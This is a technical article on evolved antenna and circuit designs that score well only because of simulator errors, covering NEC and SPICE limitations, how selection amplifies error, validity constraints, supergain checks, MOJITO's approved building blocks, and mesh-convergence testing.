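# Detecting evolved circuits and antennas that work only in simulation

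## How a design can work in the simulator and nowhere else

Since the 1990s, engineers have used evolutionary search, an automated process of trial and selection, to design antennas and electronic circuits. A program creates a population of candidate designs, usually at random, and a simulator predicts how each would behave. The engineer supplies a fitness function, a formula that turns the predicted behaviour into a score. The program discards the low scorers and replaces them with altered copies of the high scorers, made by changing a few dimensions or components (mutation) or combining parts of two designs (crossover). *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this with horse breeding, where the breeder decides which animals will mate. A run may take a few thousand simulations or several million, and the winning design often has a shape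 that no engineer would have drawn.

A simulator-only design gets its good score from an error or omission in the simulator and loses that score on the test bench. Such designs can arise because researchers usually build nothing until the search is over. This risk is common in the field. Among the 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected, one group concerns runs that exposed and exploited unknown bugs in the researchers' software or hardware, and another concerns fitness functions that rewarded something the researchers did not intend.

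### What NEC and SPICE compute

The usual simulator for wire antennas is NEC, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code. According to the summary in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NEC2. Method of Moments Antenna Modeling Code*, it computes the currents that a signal induces on wires and metal surfaces, in free space or over a ground plane. The user divides each wire into short straight segments. NEC simultaneously solves equations that link the current on each segment to the fields of all the others, then uses the currents to calculate the antenna's impedance and its gain, which is how strongly it radiates in each direction.

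The calculation rests on several assumptions, which the NEC-2 user's guide lists in *Section II*, its chapter on modelling structures. In the basic version, NEC treats the current in a wire as a filament along the wire's axis, which is reasonable only if the wire is thin. It computes that current only at the centre of each segment. Two wires that cross anywhere except at their ends have no electrical connection in the model, although real wires would touch. NEC also treats the metal as a perfect conductor unless the user specifies otherwise.

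SPICE is the standard family of programs for simulating electronic circuits. Its input is a list of components, each with a value and the names of the points it connects. *SPICE Version 2G6 User's Guide* (Vladimirescu, Zhang and colleagues) describes three main analyses: dc, for the steady state; ac, for small signals across a range of frequencies; and transient, for voltages and currents over a time interval set by the user. SPICE has built-in formulas for diodes and transistors, and the user supplies the parameters. The default temperature is 27 °C.

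A SPICE component list doesn't describe the circuit's physical layout. Two connections that run side by side on a real board influence each other, but SPICE simulates this only if the engineer adds a component to represent the coupling. SPICE also accepts any resistor value except zero, even a negative one, which describes a part that delivers energy instead of absorbing it.

Koza, Al-Sakran and colleagues (2007), in *Automated Synthesis of a Fixed-Length Loaded Symmetric Dipole Antenna*, point out that the circuit and antenna simulators both read and write plain text, so a search program can run either one without human help. This makes evolutionary design feasible, but it also means that no engineer looks at the intermediate designs. An engineer would immediately notice a negative resistor or a pair of crossed wires.

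### Five sources of a false score

Model error comes from physics that the simulator leaves out or simplifies. In antennas, the classic example is lossless metal. A small antenna can surround itself with strong fields that store energy without radiating it, and if the metal conducts perfectly, the currents that sustain those fields lose no power. The simulated antenna then shows far more gain than its size should allow, which engineers call supergain. In copper, the same currents would turn the power into heat. Linden (1997), in *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms*, warns designers to consider this possibility before they build a high-gain design, though the warning does not describe an antenna that actually failed this way. Modest supergain can also be real. Linden built and tested a Yagi (a row of parallel rods, like an old rooftop television aerial)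 with about 17 decibels of gain, where the usual size limit would have allowed about 10, a difference of about a factor of five in power.

Linden also measured a model error directly. The antenna, several wires joined end to end above a metal sheet, was meant to cover the sky evenly. With the sheet modelled as infinite, NEC predicted that the gain would vary by about 1 dB. Over the real sheet, 1.2 metres square, it varied by about 5 dB because waves reflect from the edges. Linden chose this simplification knowingly, because the search needed several thousand simulations, and each took a few seconds with an infinite sheet but more than 24 hours with an accurate finite one. The antenna still gave the intended broad coverage, so an error of this size can make a design look better than it is without making it useless.

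Discretization error comes from dividing a structure or a time span too coarsely. When a capacitor discharges through a resistor, 36.8% of the voltage remains after one time constant (resistance times capacitance). The trapezoidal rule, a standard method for stepping a circuit through time, gives 33.3% if it covers that interval in a single step. If the step covers four time constants, the rule gives -33.3%, while the true figure is 1.8%. A capacitor and resistor alone cannot produce that reversed voltage, but a fitness function that rewards negative swings would still give the circuit credit for it. SPICE programs shorten their steps to keep such errors small. In NEC the user chooses the segments, and the shape of the pieces can matter as much as their number. *Section II* compares two models of a metal sphere, one with 196 surface patches that are long and narrow near the poles, and one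 with 192 patches of more even proportions. The second agreed much better with experiment.

A simulator can also be accurate for ordinary designs and wrong for extreme ones, because its formulas hold only within a certain range of values. A blog post, *evolutionary algorithms and analog electronic circuits*, describes an evolved inverter, a circuit whose output goes high when its input goes low. The circuit looked as though it might work, but it drew up to 200 milliamperes from the power supply and pushed 210 milliamperes into the base of a small transistor, a 2N3904. The blogger judged that this would probably have broken the transistor. The fitness function did not penalise power use, and SPICE will compute a transistor current of 100 amperes just as it would one of a milliampere. NEC has a similar problem with overlapping wires, for which *Section II* calls the results "meaningless". Linden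 tried evolving branching, tree-like antennas and concluded that the tangled early results had "almost certainly" violated the simulator's assumptions. Both the blogger's and Linden's conclusions are expert judgements about simulated designs.

A test coverage gap occurs when the fitness function never tests some condition that the design will meet in use, even though the simulator makes no mistake. In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) describe an evolved OR gate, whose output should be high when either input is high. During the search, the two inputs stepped through their four combinations in one fixed order, and the gate responded well. When the engineers later tested every transition between combinations, the output fell very slowly after some of them. Simulating all the transitions in SPICE could have revealed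 this from the start, but the simulation would have taken longer.

Antenna designers face the same gap with frequency. Koza and colleagues used the gain that NEC computed at a single frequency as their fitness. The best antenna reached 12.43 dBi (decibels relative to an antenna that radiates equally in all directions) at 2,450 MHz, the middle of the intended band. They computed the gain at the band's edges only after the run, and found 11.39 dBi at 2,400 MHz and 10.34 dBi at 2,500 MHz. They considered this reasonable behaviour, and it probably is, but the fitness function did not guarantee it, because an antenna with the same gain at 2,450 MHz and a much sharper drop at the edges would have earned the same score.

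Finally, a design may depend on dimensions too exact to manufacture. Linden notes that an antenna with a bandwidth below 1% must be built very precisely, because a slight change in size shifts the frequency at which it works best. Suppose an antenna operates at 1,600 MHz with a bandwidth of 0.5%, or 8 MHz. A rod half a wavelength long measures about 94 millimetres. If the workshop cuts it half a millimetre too long, its resonant frequency falls by about 8 MHz, out of the intended band.

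Only model error, discretization error and out-of-range values are strictly simulator errors. The OR gate's slow transitions were a matter of what the engineers had tested, and NEC's result for the narrowband antenna may be entirely correct for the antenna as drawn. It still makes sense to treat all five together, because in each case the simulated score differs from the measured performance, and an engineer who sees a disappointing measurement does not know in advance which of the five is responsible. The checks also overlap. For instance, varying a design's dimensions slightly tests manufacturing tolerance, but it can also expose a high score that depended on a numerical accident at one exact geometry.

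### Why selection gathers error

It would be natural to think that a simulator with small errors, as often too low as too high, must give a fair picture of the winning design. It does not, because the winner is not a typical candidate. Write S for the observed score, Q for the true quality and E for the error:

S = Q + E

Suppose that across the candidates Q and E are independent and normally distributed (the familiar bell curve) around zero, with variances σ_Q² and σ_E². The program selects on S alone. For a candidate with observed score s, the expected true quality is

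expected Q = s × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

The fraction is the covariance of Q with S divided by the variance of S. Because the error is independent of the quality, that covariance is σ_Q². The rest of the score, a share of σ_E² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²), is error. If the errors have half the standard deviation of the true differences in quality, they make up a fifth of the winner's score on average. If the two standard deviations are equal, the share is one half, because Q and E are interchangeable in the sum and so contribute the same amount on average.

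With 10,000 candidates and both standard deviations equal to 1, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.85 on average, so the winning score should be near 3.85 × 1.41, or 5.45. Half of this is error, which leaves an expected true quality of about 2.7. Only about one in 300 randomly picked candidates would have an error as large as the winner's. The best design among the 10,000 has a true quality of about 3.85, but the program has most likely selected a different one with a more favorable error.

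| Candidates | Winner's observed score | Winner's true quality | Best true quality available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

All the figures are averages. A longer search does find better designs, but the overstatement grows along with them.

Linden argues that a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search, needs only a correct ranking of the candidates, so a fast and rather inaccurate simulator will often do. This is right about errors that all candidates share. If a simulator overstates every antenna's gain by 2 dB, the ranking does not change. Errors that differ from one design to the next are a problem because they can change the ranking, and therefore which designs are selected. Žaloudek and Sekanina evolved digital circuits at the transistor level using a fast, imperfect simulator, and confined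 the search to what they considered reasonable designs. This let them explore more candidates than SPICE would have allowed, but later checking showed that some of the evolved circuits behaved incorrectly.

The normal model is too simple in at least two respects, and both make the problem worse. Real simulator errors depend on the type of design. NEC, for example, may be very accurate for widely spaced wires and badly wrong for overlapping ones. A simulator might be exact for 999 designs in every 1,000 and add 10 points to the score of the remaining one. The standard deviation of its error is only about 0.3, a third of that in the example above. Yet among 10,000 candidates, about ten will get the extra 10 points, and one of those ten will almost certainly win, with an observed score near 11.5 and a true quality near 1.5. The winner is therefore worse than the one in the earlier example, where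 the simulator was slightly wrong about every design.

An evolving population also differs from a set of independent draws because its members inherit errors. A simulator normally gives the same design the same error every time, and it gives similar designs similar errors. Offspring therefore inherit the crossed wires or the excessive current along with the score that these produced, and mutation then refines them. If the error were fresh noise in each simulation, the offspring of a lucky parent would tend to score lower. A flaw that one candidate in 1,000 has at the start can be present in most of the population some generations later. Repeating the same simulation will not reveal it, and a second simulator helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. Stoica and colleagues, reviewing their own evolved circuits and those of other groups, observed that such designs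 do not normally work outside the specific model and the tight conditions in which they evolved. That is a practitioners' impression and not a count, but it is about what one would expect from inherited error.

The available checks differ a good deal in how much computation and labor they require. Validity constraints, which reject or penalize designs that the simulator cannot model reliably, add almost no work and can run inside the search. Convergence tests require more, because they repeat a simulation with finer segments or smaller time steps. Re-simulation with an independent solver or a fuller model, retests under conditions that the fitness function left out, and tolerance analysis, which may need hundreds of simulated copies of one design, require more still. A prototype requires materials, a workshop and a measuring range. Scoring candidates in hardware as well as in simulation while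 the search is still running is the most demanding check.

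## Validity rules and physical limits applied during the search

Validity constraints take little computing time to check because most of them need only the description of a design. For example, a program can check whether an antenna's wires cross by comparing their coordinates. With 100 segments, it compares 4,950 pairs in a small fraction of a second, whereas NEC needed up to 20 seconds to simulate an antenna of about that size on the computers Linden used in 1997. Deciding what the search should do with a design that breaks a rule is harder.

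### Rejecting, penalizing, repairing and encoding

The simplest policy is to throw away any design that breaks a rule and generate another. This works well when few designs break the rule. Suppose an antenna has ten randomly placed wires, and each of the 45 pairs has a 5% chance of crossing. If the pairs are independent, only 0.95^45 of the candidates, or about 10%, have no crossings, so the program must generate about ten designs for each one it keeps. This still takes little computing time. The bigger problem is that a design with one crossing is treated the same as one with twenty, so the search can't favor designs that are closer to being valid.

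A penalty preserves that information. Linden gives the example of ten resistors in series, each between 1 and 100 ohms, whose total must not exceed 500 ohms. The program first adds up the resistances, and if the total is too high, it assigns a bad score and skips the simulation. The average total of ten random values is 505 ohms, so this check would avoid about half the simulations in the first generation. Linden advises penalizing large violations more than small ones and making sure the score always distinguishes an invalid design from a valid but poor one.

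The right size for the penalty is hard to choose. If crossed wires add a false 10 dB to an antenna's gain and the penalty is worth only 5 dB, selection will still favour crossed wires. MOJITO, a program for designing analog circuits, avoids this by ranking designs without a penalty weight. According to Solido Design Automation's *Trustworthy Structural Synthesis and Expert Knowledge Extraction*, a patent application that describes the program, any valid design ranks above any invalid one, and of two invalid designs, the one with the smaller violation ranks higher.

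Repair means changing an invalid design until it obeys the rule. With the ten resistors, the program could multiply every value by 500 and divide by the total. But if the total is 600 ohms, a 1-ohm resistor becomes 0.83 ohms, below the permitted minimum, so repairing one violation can create another. Repair also turns many different sets of genes (the numbers that describe a design) into the same circuit, and the search may simulate that circuit repeatedly. Linden used something close to repair for Yagi antennas, rescaling the spacings between the rods so that they always filled the whole boom, the bar that supports them, while keeping neighbouring rods at least 0.05 wavelengths apart.

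The last option is an encoding that cannot express an invalid design. Suppose two dimensions X and Y must add up to less than 35. Linden uses the first gene as X and the second to set Y as a fraction of 35 − X. The genes 15 and 0.4 mean X = 15 and Y = 0.4 × 20 = 8. The search wastes no simulations on invalid designs and needs no penalty for them. Linden prefers this method and reports that it handled all the constraints on the antennas optimized in the thesis.

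Encoding can unintentionally bias the search toward some valid designs over others. In this example, half of all random candidates have X above 17.5, although only a quarter of the valid combinations do. Encoding also works only if the engineer has thought of the right constraints. Linden warns that with a poor encoding, a search can easily arrive at designs that "simulate well but are not physically feasible".

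### The modelling rules for NEC-2

Most of the rules for wire antennas come from *Structure Modeling Guidelines*, a chapter of the NEC-2 user's guide. Linden's thesis adds several from published tests of the program, and *Within the Lines*, a guide to the limits of NEC-2, adds a few more. The middle column of the table applies the rules to the wire radius (0.9 mm) and frequency (1,600 MHz, a wavelength of 187 mm) of one of Linden's antennas.

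| Rule | Value in this example | False result that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Segments no longer than 0.1 wavelength, or 0.05 in critical regions | 18.7 mm, or 9.4 mm | A current pattern too coarse to give the right gain and impedance |
| Segments no shorter than 0.001 wavelength | 0.19 mm | Numerical error in the computed current |
| Segments longer than 8 wire radii | 7.2 mm | False ripples in the current near wire ends and the feed point |
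| Wire circumference far below one wavelength | 5.7 mm, which is acceptable | Omission of currents that flow around the wire |
| Connected wires meet at segment ends | Ends within 0.01 mm, for 10 mm segments | A broken connection where the real wires would touch |
| No segment centre inside another wire | Bends sharper than about 10° forbidden, for 10 mm segments | Meaningless currents at the bend |
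| Matching segments on close parallel wires | Equal lengths, side by side | Errors in the currents that the wires induce in each other |
| No loops smaller than 0.1 wavelength around | 18.7 mm | Wrong results for loops that NEC-2 cannot model |

Segment length has a lower limit, even though shorter segments should otherwise describe the antenna better, because NEC-2 represents the current on each segment as a sum of a constant, a sine and a cosine. Over a segment of 0.001 wavelength, the cosine stays within about five parts in a million of 1. This makes it almost the same as the constant, so the program cannot reliably determine how much of the current belongs to the constant and how much to the cosine.

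The limit of 8 radii comes from NEC-2's basic formula, which treats the current as flowing along the wire's axis, although it really flows on the surface. This makes no difference at a distance, but it does on a short, thick segment. If a segment is at least 8 radii long, the error in the field it produces on itself stays below 1%, and results can be usable down to about 2 radii. An optional, more accurate formula lowers these figures to 2 and 0.5. Linden's list gives only the lower pair, without mentioning that they depend on the option. A search that used them with the basic formula would accept segments as short as a quarter of the correct limit.

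In this example, segments must therefore be between 7.2 and 18.7 mm long. A program can choose the number of segments in each wire to meet these limits, but a 5 mm wire is too short for even one segment, so the search must reject it or switch to the other formula.

Sharp bends need a rule of their own because evolved antennas often fold back on themselves. If two wires of radius *a* meet at an angle θ, the centre of a segment of length Δ lies at a distance (Δ/2) sin θ from the axis of the other wire. To keep it outside that wire, the design must satisfy

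sin θ > 2*a*/Δ

With 10 mm segments and a radius of 0.9 mm, the angle between joined wires must exceed about 10 degrees. Even then, the user's guide warns that the current near the junction may be unreliable.

Another error arises where a thick wire joins a thin one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020) explains in the manual for NEC-5, a later program, that NEC-2 converges to the wrong solution at such a step in radius. Adding segments therefore doesn't remove the error, and a rule is a better defence here than a finer mesh. The easiest rule is to use one wire diameter for the whole antenna, as Linden's Yagi encoding did with a single gene.

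Some of the rules are only rough advice. *Within the Lines* recommends keeping crossing wires several diameters apart but says there is no hard limit. A strict minimum spacing would exclude some antennas that NEC-2 models quite well, while a lenient one would admit some that it doesn't model well. A design can also pass every geometric rule and still have a faulty model, which is one reason engineers use the average gain test, a check on the total radiated power.

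The number of simulator-only designs these rules have stopped is hard to estimate, because rejected candidates are never built and tested. The best available evidence is indirect, such as Linden's tangled tree antennas, which apparently violated the simulator's assumptions when the encoding allowed it.

### Supergain and the limit on size

The geometric rules do not prevent supergain, because a supergain antenna can consist of well-separated, properly divided wires. The error lies in the metal. Linden defines gain by comparison with the power that goes into the antenna, and directivity by comparison with the power that actually leaves it as radio waves:

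gain = directivity × (radiated power / input power)

If the metal is lossless, the fraction equals 1 however large the currents are.

A small antenna can achieve high directivity by cancellation. For example, when two parallel wires one fiftieth of a wavelength apart carry equal and opposite currents, their waves cancel completely at right angles to the line joining the wires. Along that line, one wave travels slightly farther than the other, so about 13% of what a single wire would produce remains. To match a single wire's signal, each wire must carry about eight times the current, which in real metal produces about 63 times the heat in each wire.

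Linden gives a rule of thumb for recognizing such antennas. If the largest dimension is 2*a* and the wavelength is λ, an antenna is in supergain when

gain > 4*a*/λ

The gain should not exceed twice the antenna's length in wavelengths. For the Yagi that Linden built, whose boom was 5.16 wavelengths long, this limit is 10.3. Linden obtains 10.37, or 10.16 dB, apparently by including the length of the rods. The real antenna reached about 17 dB, so a search that rejected every design above the limit would have discarded it.

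Conventional Yagis also exceed the limit. Linden computed the gain of three, with booms of 3.60, 5.16 and 6.10 wavelengths, and they reached 15.9, 17.0 and 17.8 dBi, each about 7 dB above the limit. A half-wave dipole exceeds it too, with a gain of 1.64 where the formula allows 1. Linden took the formula from a 1948 paper by L. J. Chu about omnidirectional antennas, which may explain why it suits Yagis poorly, since they concentrate their power in one direction. The limit is more useful for flagging designs to recheck than as a constraint inside the search, and Linden recommends roughly that use.

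During the Yagi runs Linden used a different safeguard. The search had been producing antennas with extraordinarily low impedances, which Linden believed to be in supergain and impossible to build. Linden therefore added a penalty based on the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which measures how badly an antenna's impedance matches its cable. A perfect match has a VSWR of 1. The search minimized

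F = −G + C × VSWR

where G is the gain in decibels, and C is 1 if the VSWR exceeds 3, and 0.1 otherwise. On a 50-ohm cable an antenna with a resistance of 0.5 ohms has a VSWR of 100, which outweighs any gain that the search could find. The winning 5.16-wavelength design had a computed VSWR of 2.8, just inside the limit.

This is good evidence that the search drifted towards suspicious designs and that a penalty steered it away from them. Linden judged that those designs would have failed, but the thesis reports no measurements of them. The penalty is also an indirect test, because impedance depends on the current at the feed point, and an antenna can match its cable well while other rods carry very heavy currents.

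A more direct remedy is to simulate real metal. NEC-2 accepts a conductivity for each wire, and because this does not increase the number of equations, the simulation takes hardly any longer. If R_rad stands for the resistance that represents radiation and R_loss for the resistance that represents heating, both measured at the same point, the share of power that the antenna radiates is

R_rad / (R_rad + R_loss)

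For a half-wave rod of copper wire 1.8 mm thick, standard formulas give a loss resistance (R_loss) of about 0.09 ohms at 1,600 MHz. An ordinary dipole has a radiation resistance (R_rad) of about 73 ohms, so it loses only about 0.1% of its power. If an antenna's currents cancel enough to reduce R_rad to 0.1 ohms, it loses nearly half its power. At 0.01 ohms it loses 90%, and its gain drops by 10 dB. Because the simulator lowers the score in proportion to the real loss, the user doesn't have to choose a threshold. A Yagi with modest supergain keeps nearly all of its gain, so false alarms are much less likely.

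Extreme designs can have problems other than metal loss. Linden's evolved Yagi had a computed gain of 17.6 dBi at 432 MHz but only 6.4 dBi at 440 MHz, where a conventional Yagi of the same length still had 17.1 dBi. Simulating only 432 MHz would not reveal this drop, even with copper loss in the model.

### Circuits evolved without design knowledge

Some of the best-known researchers in circuit design left out such rules on purpose. John Koza's group used genetic programming, a form of evolutionary search in which each candidate is a small program, here a set of instructions for building a circuit. *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Jones and colleagues, 2004) explains that the group's earlier runs used no elementary knowledge about analog circuits because the group wanted to show what evolution could do with "clean hands".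 The software removed isolated subcircuits and dangling components, but not circuits that drew enormous currents or had no connection to the input signal, the output or the power supply.

Koza and colleagues saw this as one reason for optimism, because it meant that easy improvements remained. They planned to remove badly flawed circuits and limit resistor and capacitor values to a range of three orders of magnitude. They also planned to give the search ready-made groups of transistors, such as the current mirror, which copies a current from one part of a circuit to another. A rule against excessive current would presumably have excluded the evolved inverter that drew 200 milliamperes.

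Such rules can also shorten a search. Koza and colleagues reproduce figures from Thanwa Sripramong's 2001 doctoral thesis. One run without a library of known subcircuits was still unfinished after 199 generations and about 2 million candidate circuits. Three runs with the library finished within 18 generations, after 80,000 to 95,000 candidates. Four runs are too few for a precise estimate, but a difference of more than twentyfold is unlikely to be due to chance.

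McConaghy and Gielen, who had worked on commercial design tools, explain in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* why industry did not adopt evolved circuits. Their first reason is the cost of a failed chip. The masks for manufacturing a chip can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and if the chip fails, the company must pay again and also loses time. Engineers therefore reuse circuit topologies (arrangements of components and connections) that have already worked in several generations of chips, while an evolved topology has no such history.

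McConaghy and Gielen also point out that human designers follow many validity rules without writing them down. Designers know that SPICE's transistor models are poor in certain operating regions, such as where the formulas switch between regions, and they avoid operating transistors there. They design each transistor to work in one particular region. Genetic programming is not given an intended region for each transistor, so it cannot check whether a transistor has left it.

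Some writers use the word "cheat" for a design that scores well but proves useless on inspection, such as a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors. The engineer can add a limit on the ratio of width to length, but must first notice the problem and then run the search again, and the next design may exploit another loophole. In its application, Solido Design Automation also complains that plugging such holes is tedious and never guarantees a trustworthy circuit.

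More thorough simulation was too slow to be a practical substitute. McConaghy and Gielen assumed 8 combinations of operating conditions, 10 random variations in manufacture and one minute per simulation, then multiplied the total by 10 to account for the effects of physical layout. On those assumptions, a search through 100 million designs would have taken about 150 years on 1,000 computers of the time. The most promising way to shorten the search was to simulate far fewer bad designs.

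### MOJITO and approved building blocks

MOJITO replaces the growing list of prohibitions with an encoding. Experts supply building blocks they already trust, and a grammar defines how the blocks may fit together. An atomic block is a single component, such as a transistor or capacitor. A compound block is a fixed combination of smaller blocks. A flexible block offers a choice, for example between two kinds of amplifier input. The search can change these choices and the component sizes, but it cannot connect parts in ways the grammar does not allow.

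The number of possible circuits is calculated by adding the versions of each alternative in a flexible block and multiplying the numbers of versions of the parts in a compound block. An amplifier stage with 2 possible inputs and 3 possible loads has 6 versions. If the designer may also attach one of 5 second stages, there are 30 two-stage amplifiers in addition to the 6 single-stage ones, or 36 in all. Choices that must agree count only once. For example, the two transistors of a current mirror must be the same type, so the mirror has two versions instead of four.

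McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues tested the first version on operational amplifiers in *Simultaneous Multi-Topology Multi-Objective Sizing Across Thousands of Analog Circuit Topologies*. It covered 3,528 topologies, and adding one more family of amplifier stages raised the total to 101,904. By Solido Design Automation's count, even the smaller number was about 50 times as many as earlier systems with trusted topologies had offered.

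MOJITO also restores the designers' unwritten rules about operating regions. Its genes specify currents and voltages, and the program uses a table of 350,000 operating points, calculated in advance with SPICE, to look up the transistor widths that would produce them. Because the currents and voltages are already known, the program can check by simple arithmetic whether each transistor is in its intended region, and can reject a circuit that fails without running a new simulation.

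The search looks for the best compromises between goals such as low power use and high speed. It keeps a design if no other valid design is at least as good on every goal and better on one. It also sorts candidates into layers by age, so that new ones do not immediately compete with old ones. Otherwise, a promising new topology with roughly chosen component sizes would lose to an inferior one that the search had been refining for many generations.

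McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2011) report results that compete with human designs, and a search orders of magnitude faster than open-ended ones, in *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies*. A later version, MOJITO-R, accounts for manufacturing variation. *Variation-Aware Structural Synthesis of Analog Circuits* reports that one run returned 78,643 designs with 982 topologies, each a different compromise between power, area, performance and yield.

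The 2011 paper calls these circuits "trustworthy by construction". This fairly describes their structure, but the grammar does not improve SPICE's transistor models or, by itself, account for unwanted coupling between wires on a finished chip. A circuit of approved blocks can therefore still get a simulated score that the finished chip does not match. The cause is less likely to be bizarre, though, and an engineer who recognizes the blocks knows where to look for it.

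### The cost in novelty

Engineers turned to evolution to find designs they would not have thought of, and one objection to validity rules is that a search confined to approved parts cannot find them. Linden's work supports this objection. For one antenna, a vertical wire with a folded element attached, Linden simulated all 65,536 combinations of six dimensions. The 47 best were all asymmetric, although the goal was even coverage of the sky and an engineer would probably have started from a symmetric shape. A rule requiring symmetry would have seemed sensible but would have excluded all 47. Koza and colleagues also obtained two patentable new inventions from runs without such rules.

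Linden divides limits on the search into physical, simulator and intuitive ones, and advises suspicion only of the intuitive ones, such as symmetry. The ban on overlapping wires is a simulator limit. The search loses very little by it, because NEC-2's scores for antennas with overlapping wires are meaningless. Some of the excluded antennas might be excellent, but a search using NEC-2 could not have identified them.

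Approved building blocks are more restrictive because they exclude many circuits that SPICE can simulate correctly. For amplifiers, 100,000 topologies still leave plenty of room for unfamiliar combinations, but they do not help with a circuit whose function is new. Solido Design Automation acknowledges that the method applies only to problems that analog designers have already tackled.

McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic Programming with Reuse of Known Designs*, propose a compromise in which the search starts from trusted blocks but may add new structure, and trust is one of the goals traded off against the others. The program tracks each departure from the known blocks and rewards it only if it improves performance. The engineer then has a small novel part to examine instead of an entirely unfamiliar circuit. But performance is still measured in a simulator, so a departure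 that exploits a SPICE error would also be rewarded, and the engineer has to judge whether the improvement is real.

How much freedom to allow the search also depends on how much a failed design costs. McConaghy and Gielen accept odd designs on reprogrammable hardware, where a failed attempt costs almost nothing, but not on a custom chip. Wire antennas are closer to reprogrammable hardware in this respect. Linden chose them partly because they are cheap to build and test, so an engineer can let the search try strange shapes as long as the simulator can model them.

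## Finer meshes, smaller time steps and energy balance

An antenna can satisfy every geometric rule and still get a false score because its simulated segments are too long to represent how the current varies along the wires. The usual check is a convergence test. The engineer simulates the design, divides every wire into more segments without changing any dimension, and simulates it again. If the gain changes by more than the project can tolerate, the engineer keeps refining the model until the change falls within that tolerance. The final value then replaces the original score.

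In *Converging Toward Excellence*, Cebik, a radio amateur who wrote a long series of columns on antenna modelling, simulated a lopsided wire triangle in NEC-2 and lost much of the gain as he added segments. The gain was 4.33 dBi with 21 segments, 2.45 dBi with 44 and 2.19 dBi with 88. The 21-segment model broke the rule on maximum segment length, so a validity constraint would have rejected it. But the 33-segment model apparently obeyed the rule and still overstated the gain by about 0.7 dB. A human designed this antenna, and the error was much smaller when Cebik modelled the feed in another way.

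An ordinary dipole in the same column changed by only 0.02 dB between 11 and 45 segments. Cebik concludes that the recommended minimum segment counts suit, at most, straight, symmetrical antennas. Evolved antennas are often neither, so the success of a segment count on a textbook design is weak evidence that it will work for them.

### Extrapolating to a perfect mesh

Repeated refinement also allows the engineer to estimate how much error remains. Let h be the segment length and f(h) the computed result. If the mesh is already reasonably fine, the result often follows

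f(h) = f + C h^p

where f is the value that the results approach as h shrinks to zero, C is a constant for that design, and p is the order of convergence, which describes how quickly the error falls. There are three unknowns, so the engineer needs results at three resolutions.

Suppose a simulator gives gains of 14.0, 12.0 and 11.5 dB as the engineer halves the segment length twice. Subtracting neighbouring results removes f. If h is the finest length, then

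f(4h) − f(2h) = C h^p × 2^p × (2^p − 1) = 2.0

f(2h) − f(h) = C h^p × (2^p − 1) = 0.5

Dividing one line by the other gives 2^p = 4, so p = 2. MDO Lab's *Grid Refinement Study* gives the general formula for meshes that differ by a factor r:

p = ln[(coarse − medium) / (medium − fine)] / ln r

Richardson extrapolation then estimates the value for an infinitely fine mesh:

f ≈ f(h) − [f(2h) − f(h)] / (2^p − 1) = 11.5 − 0.5/3 ≈ 11.33 dB

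The finest simulation was therefore still about 0.17 dB too high, and the original score was 2.67 dB too high. *Perspective*, a paper on refinement studies in fluid dynamics, proposes a more cautious way to report such errors. The method converts every refinement test into an equivalent doubling of the mesh with p = 2. The example above already has that form, so the margin of error is the last change, 0.5 dB, which is three times the extrapolated error.

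Cebik's triangle is a less tidy example. The number of segments roughly doubles from one model to the next (21, 44 and 88), and the gains give p ≈ 2.9 and an extrapolated gain of about 2.15 dBi, close to the finest result. The reactance (the part of the impedance that stores energy) went from −10.1 to −2.1 to +4.5 ohms, which gives p ≈ 0.3 and an extrapolated value of about 36 ohms. That figure isn't credible, because the formula is unreliable when the changes are hardly shrinking. If the changes alternate in sign, the formula gives no p at all. For this antenna, the gain had settled but the impedance was still changing, so a fitness function that also rewarded a good match to the cable would need a finer model.

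Running a convergence test on every candidate takes too much computation. For large models, NEC's solution time grows roughly as the cube of the number of segments, so doubling the segments multiplies the time by about eight. Engineers can reserve the test for the highest-scoring candidates, which need it most because selection favours overstated scores. For the same reason, a convergence test on a few ordinary antennas before the run will tend to understate the error in the winner.

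A coarse mesh can also change which design the search chooses. *Automated, physics-guided, multi-parameter design optimization for superconducting quantum devices* (2025) repeated one optimization with 3 to 10 rounds of mesh refinement in HFSS, a commercial field simulator. One length in the final design differed by up to 10% from its value on the finest mesh, and all the dimensions needed eight or more rounds to become accurate. Starting with a finer mesh around the part that caused the problem partly solved it.

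Rearranging a mesh without refining it is a useful second test, since the real device's behavior doesn't depend on how the triangles are arranged. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layered Manufacturable Pixelated Diplexers* (2024) compares nine meshes for microwave filters made of small metal pixels. The meshes differed in the number of triangles per pixel and the direction the triangles pointed, and the largest error relative to HFSS was 8.52 dB. For one of the two types of circuit board, going from 8 to 18 triangles per pixel hardly helped.

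### Why finer is not always better in NEC

The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* explains that in most simulators, finer meshes and smaller time steps should bring the discretization error towards zero, apart from rounding error. NEC-2 is an exception, because its segments must stay long compared with the wire's radius. The *NEC-5 Validation Manual* (Burke, 2019) reports that this kind of thin-wire formula loses accuracy once segments are shorter than about five radii, and that the computed current grows to absurd values when they are much shorter than one radius. On a thick half-wave dipole, the formula failed completely beyond about 300 segments, while the more accurate one in NEC-5 still gave smooth results with 5,000.

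Cebik's *Convergence Revisited* shows the decline starting much earlier. Cebik used NEC-4 to simulate a five-rod, 300 MHz Yagi antenna with fairly thick rods. The front-to-back ratio compares the forward signal with the signal behind the antenna.

| Segments per rod | Segment length, in radii | Gain (dBi) | Front-to-back ratio (dB) | Reactance (ohms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.4 | 11.20 | 13.72 | −1.15 |
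| 15 | 6.9 | 11.22 | 13.28 | 0.33 |
| 19 | 5.5 | 11.22 | 13.10 | 0.96 |
| 23 | 4.5 | 11.22 | 13.06 | 1.08 |
| 27 | 3.8 | 11.22 | 13.10 | 0.94 |
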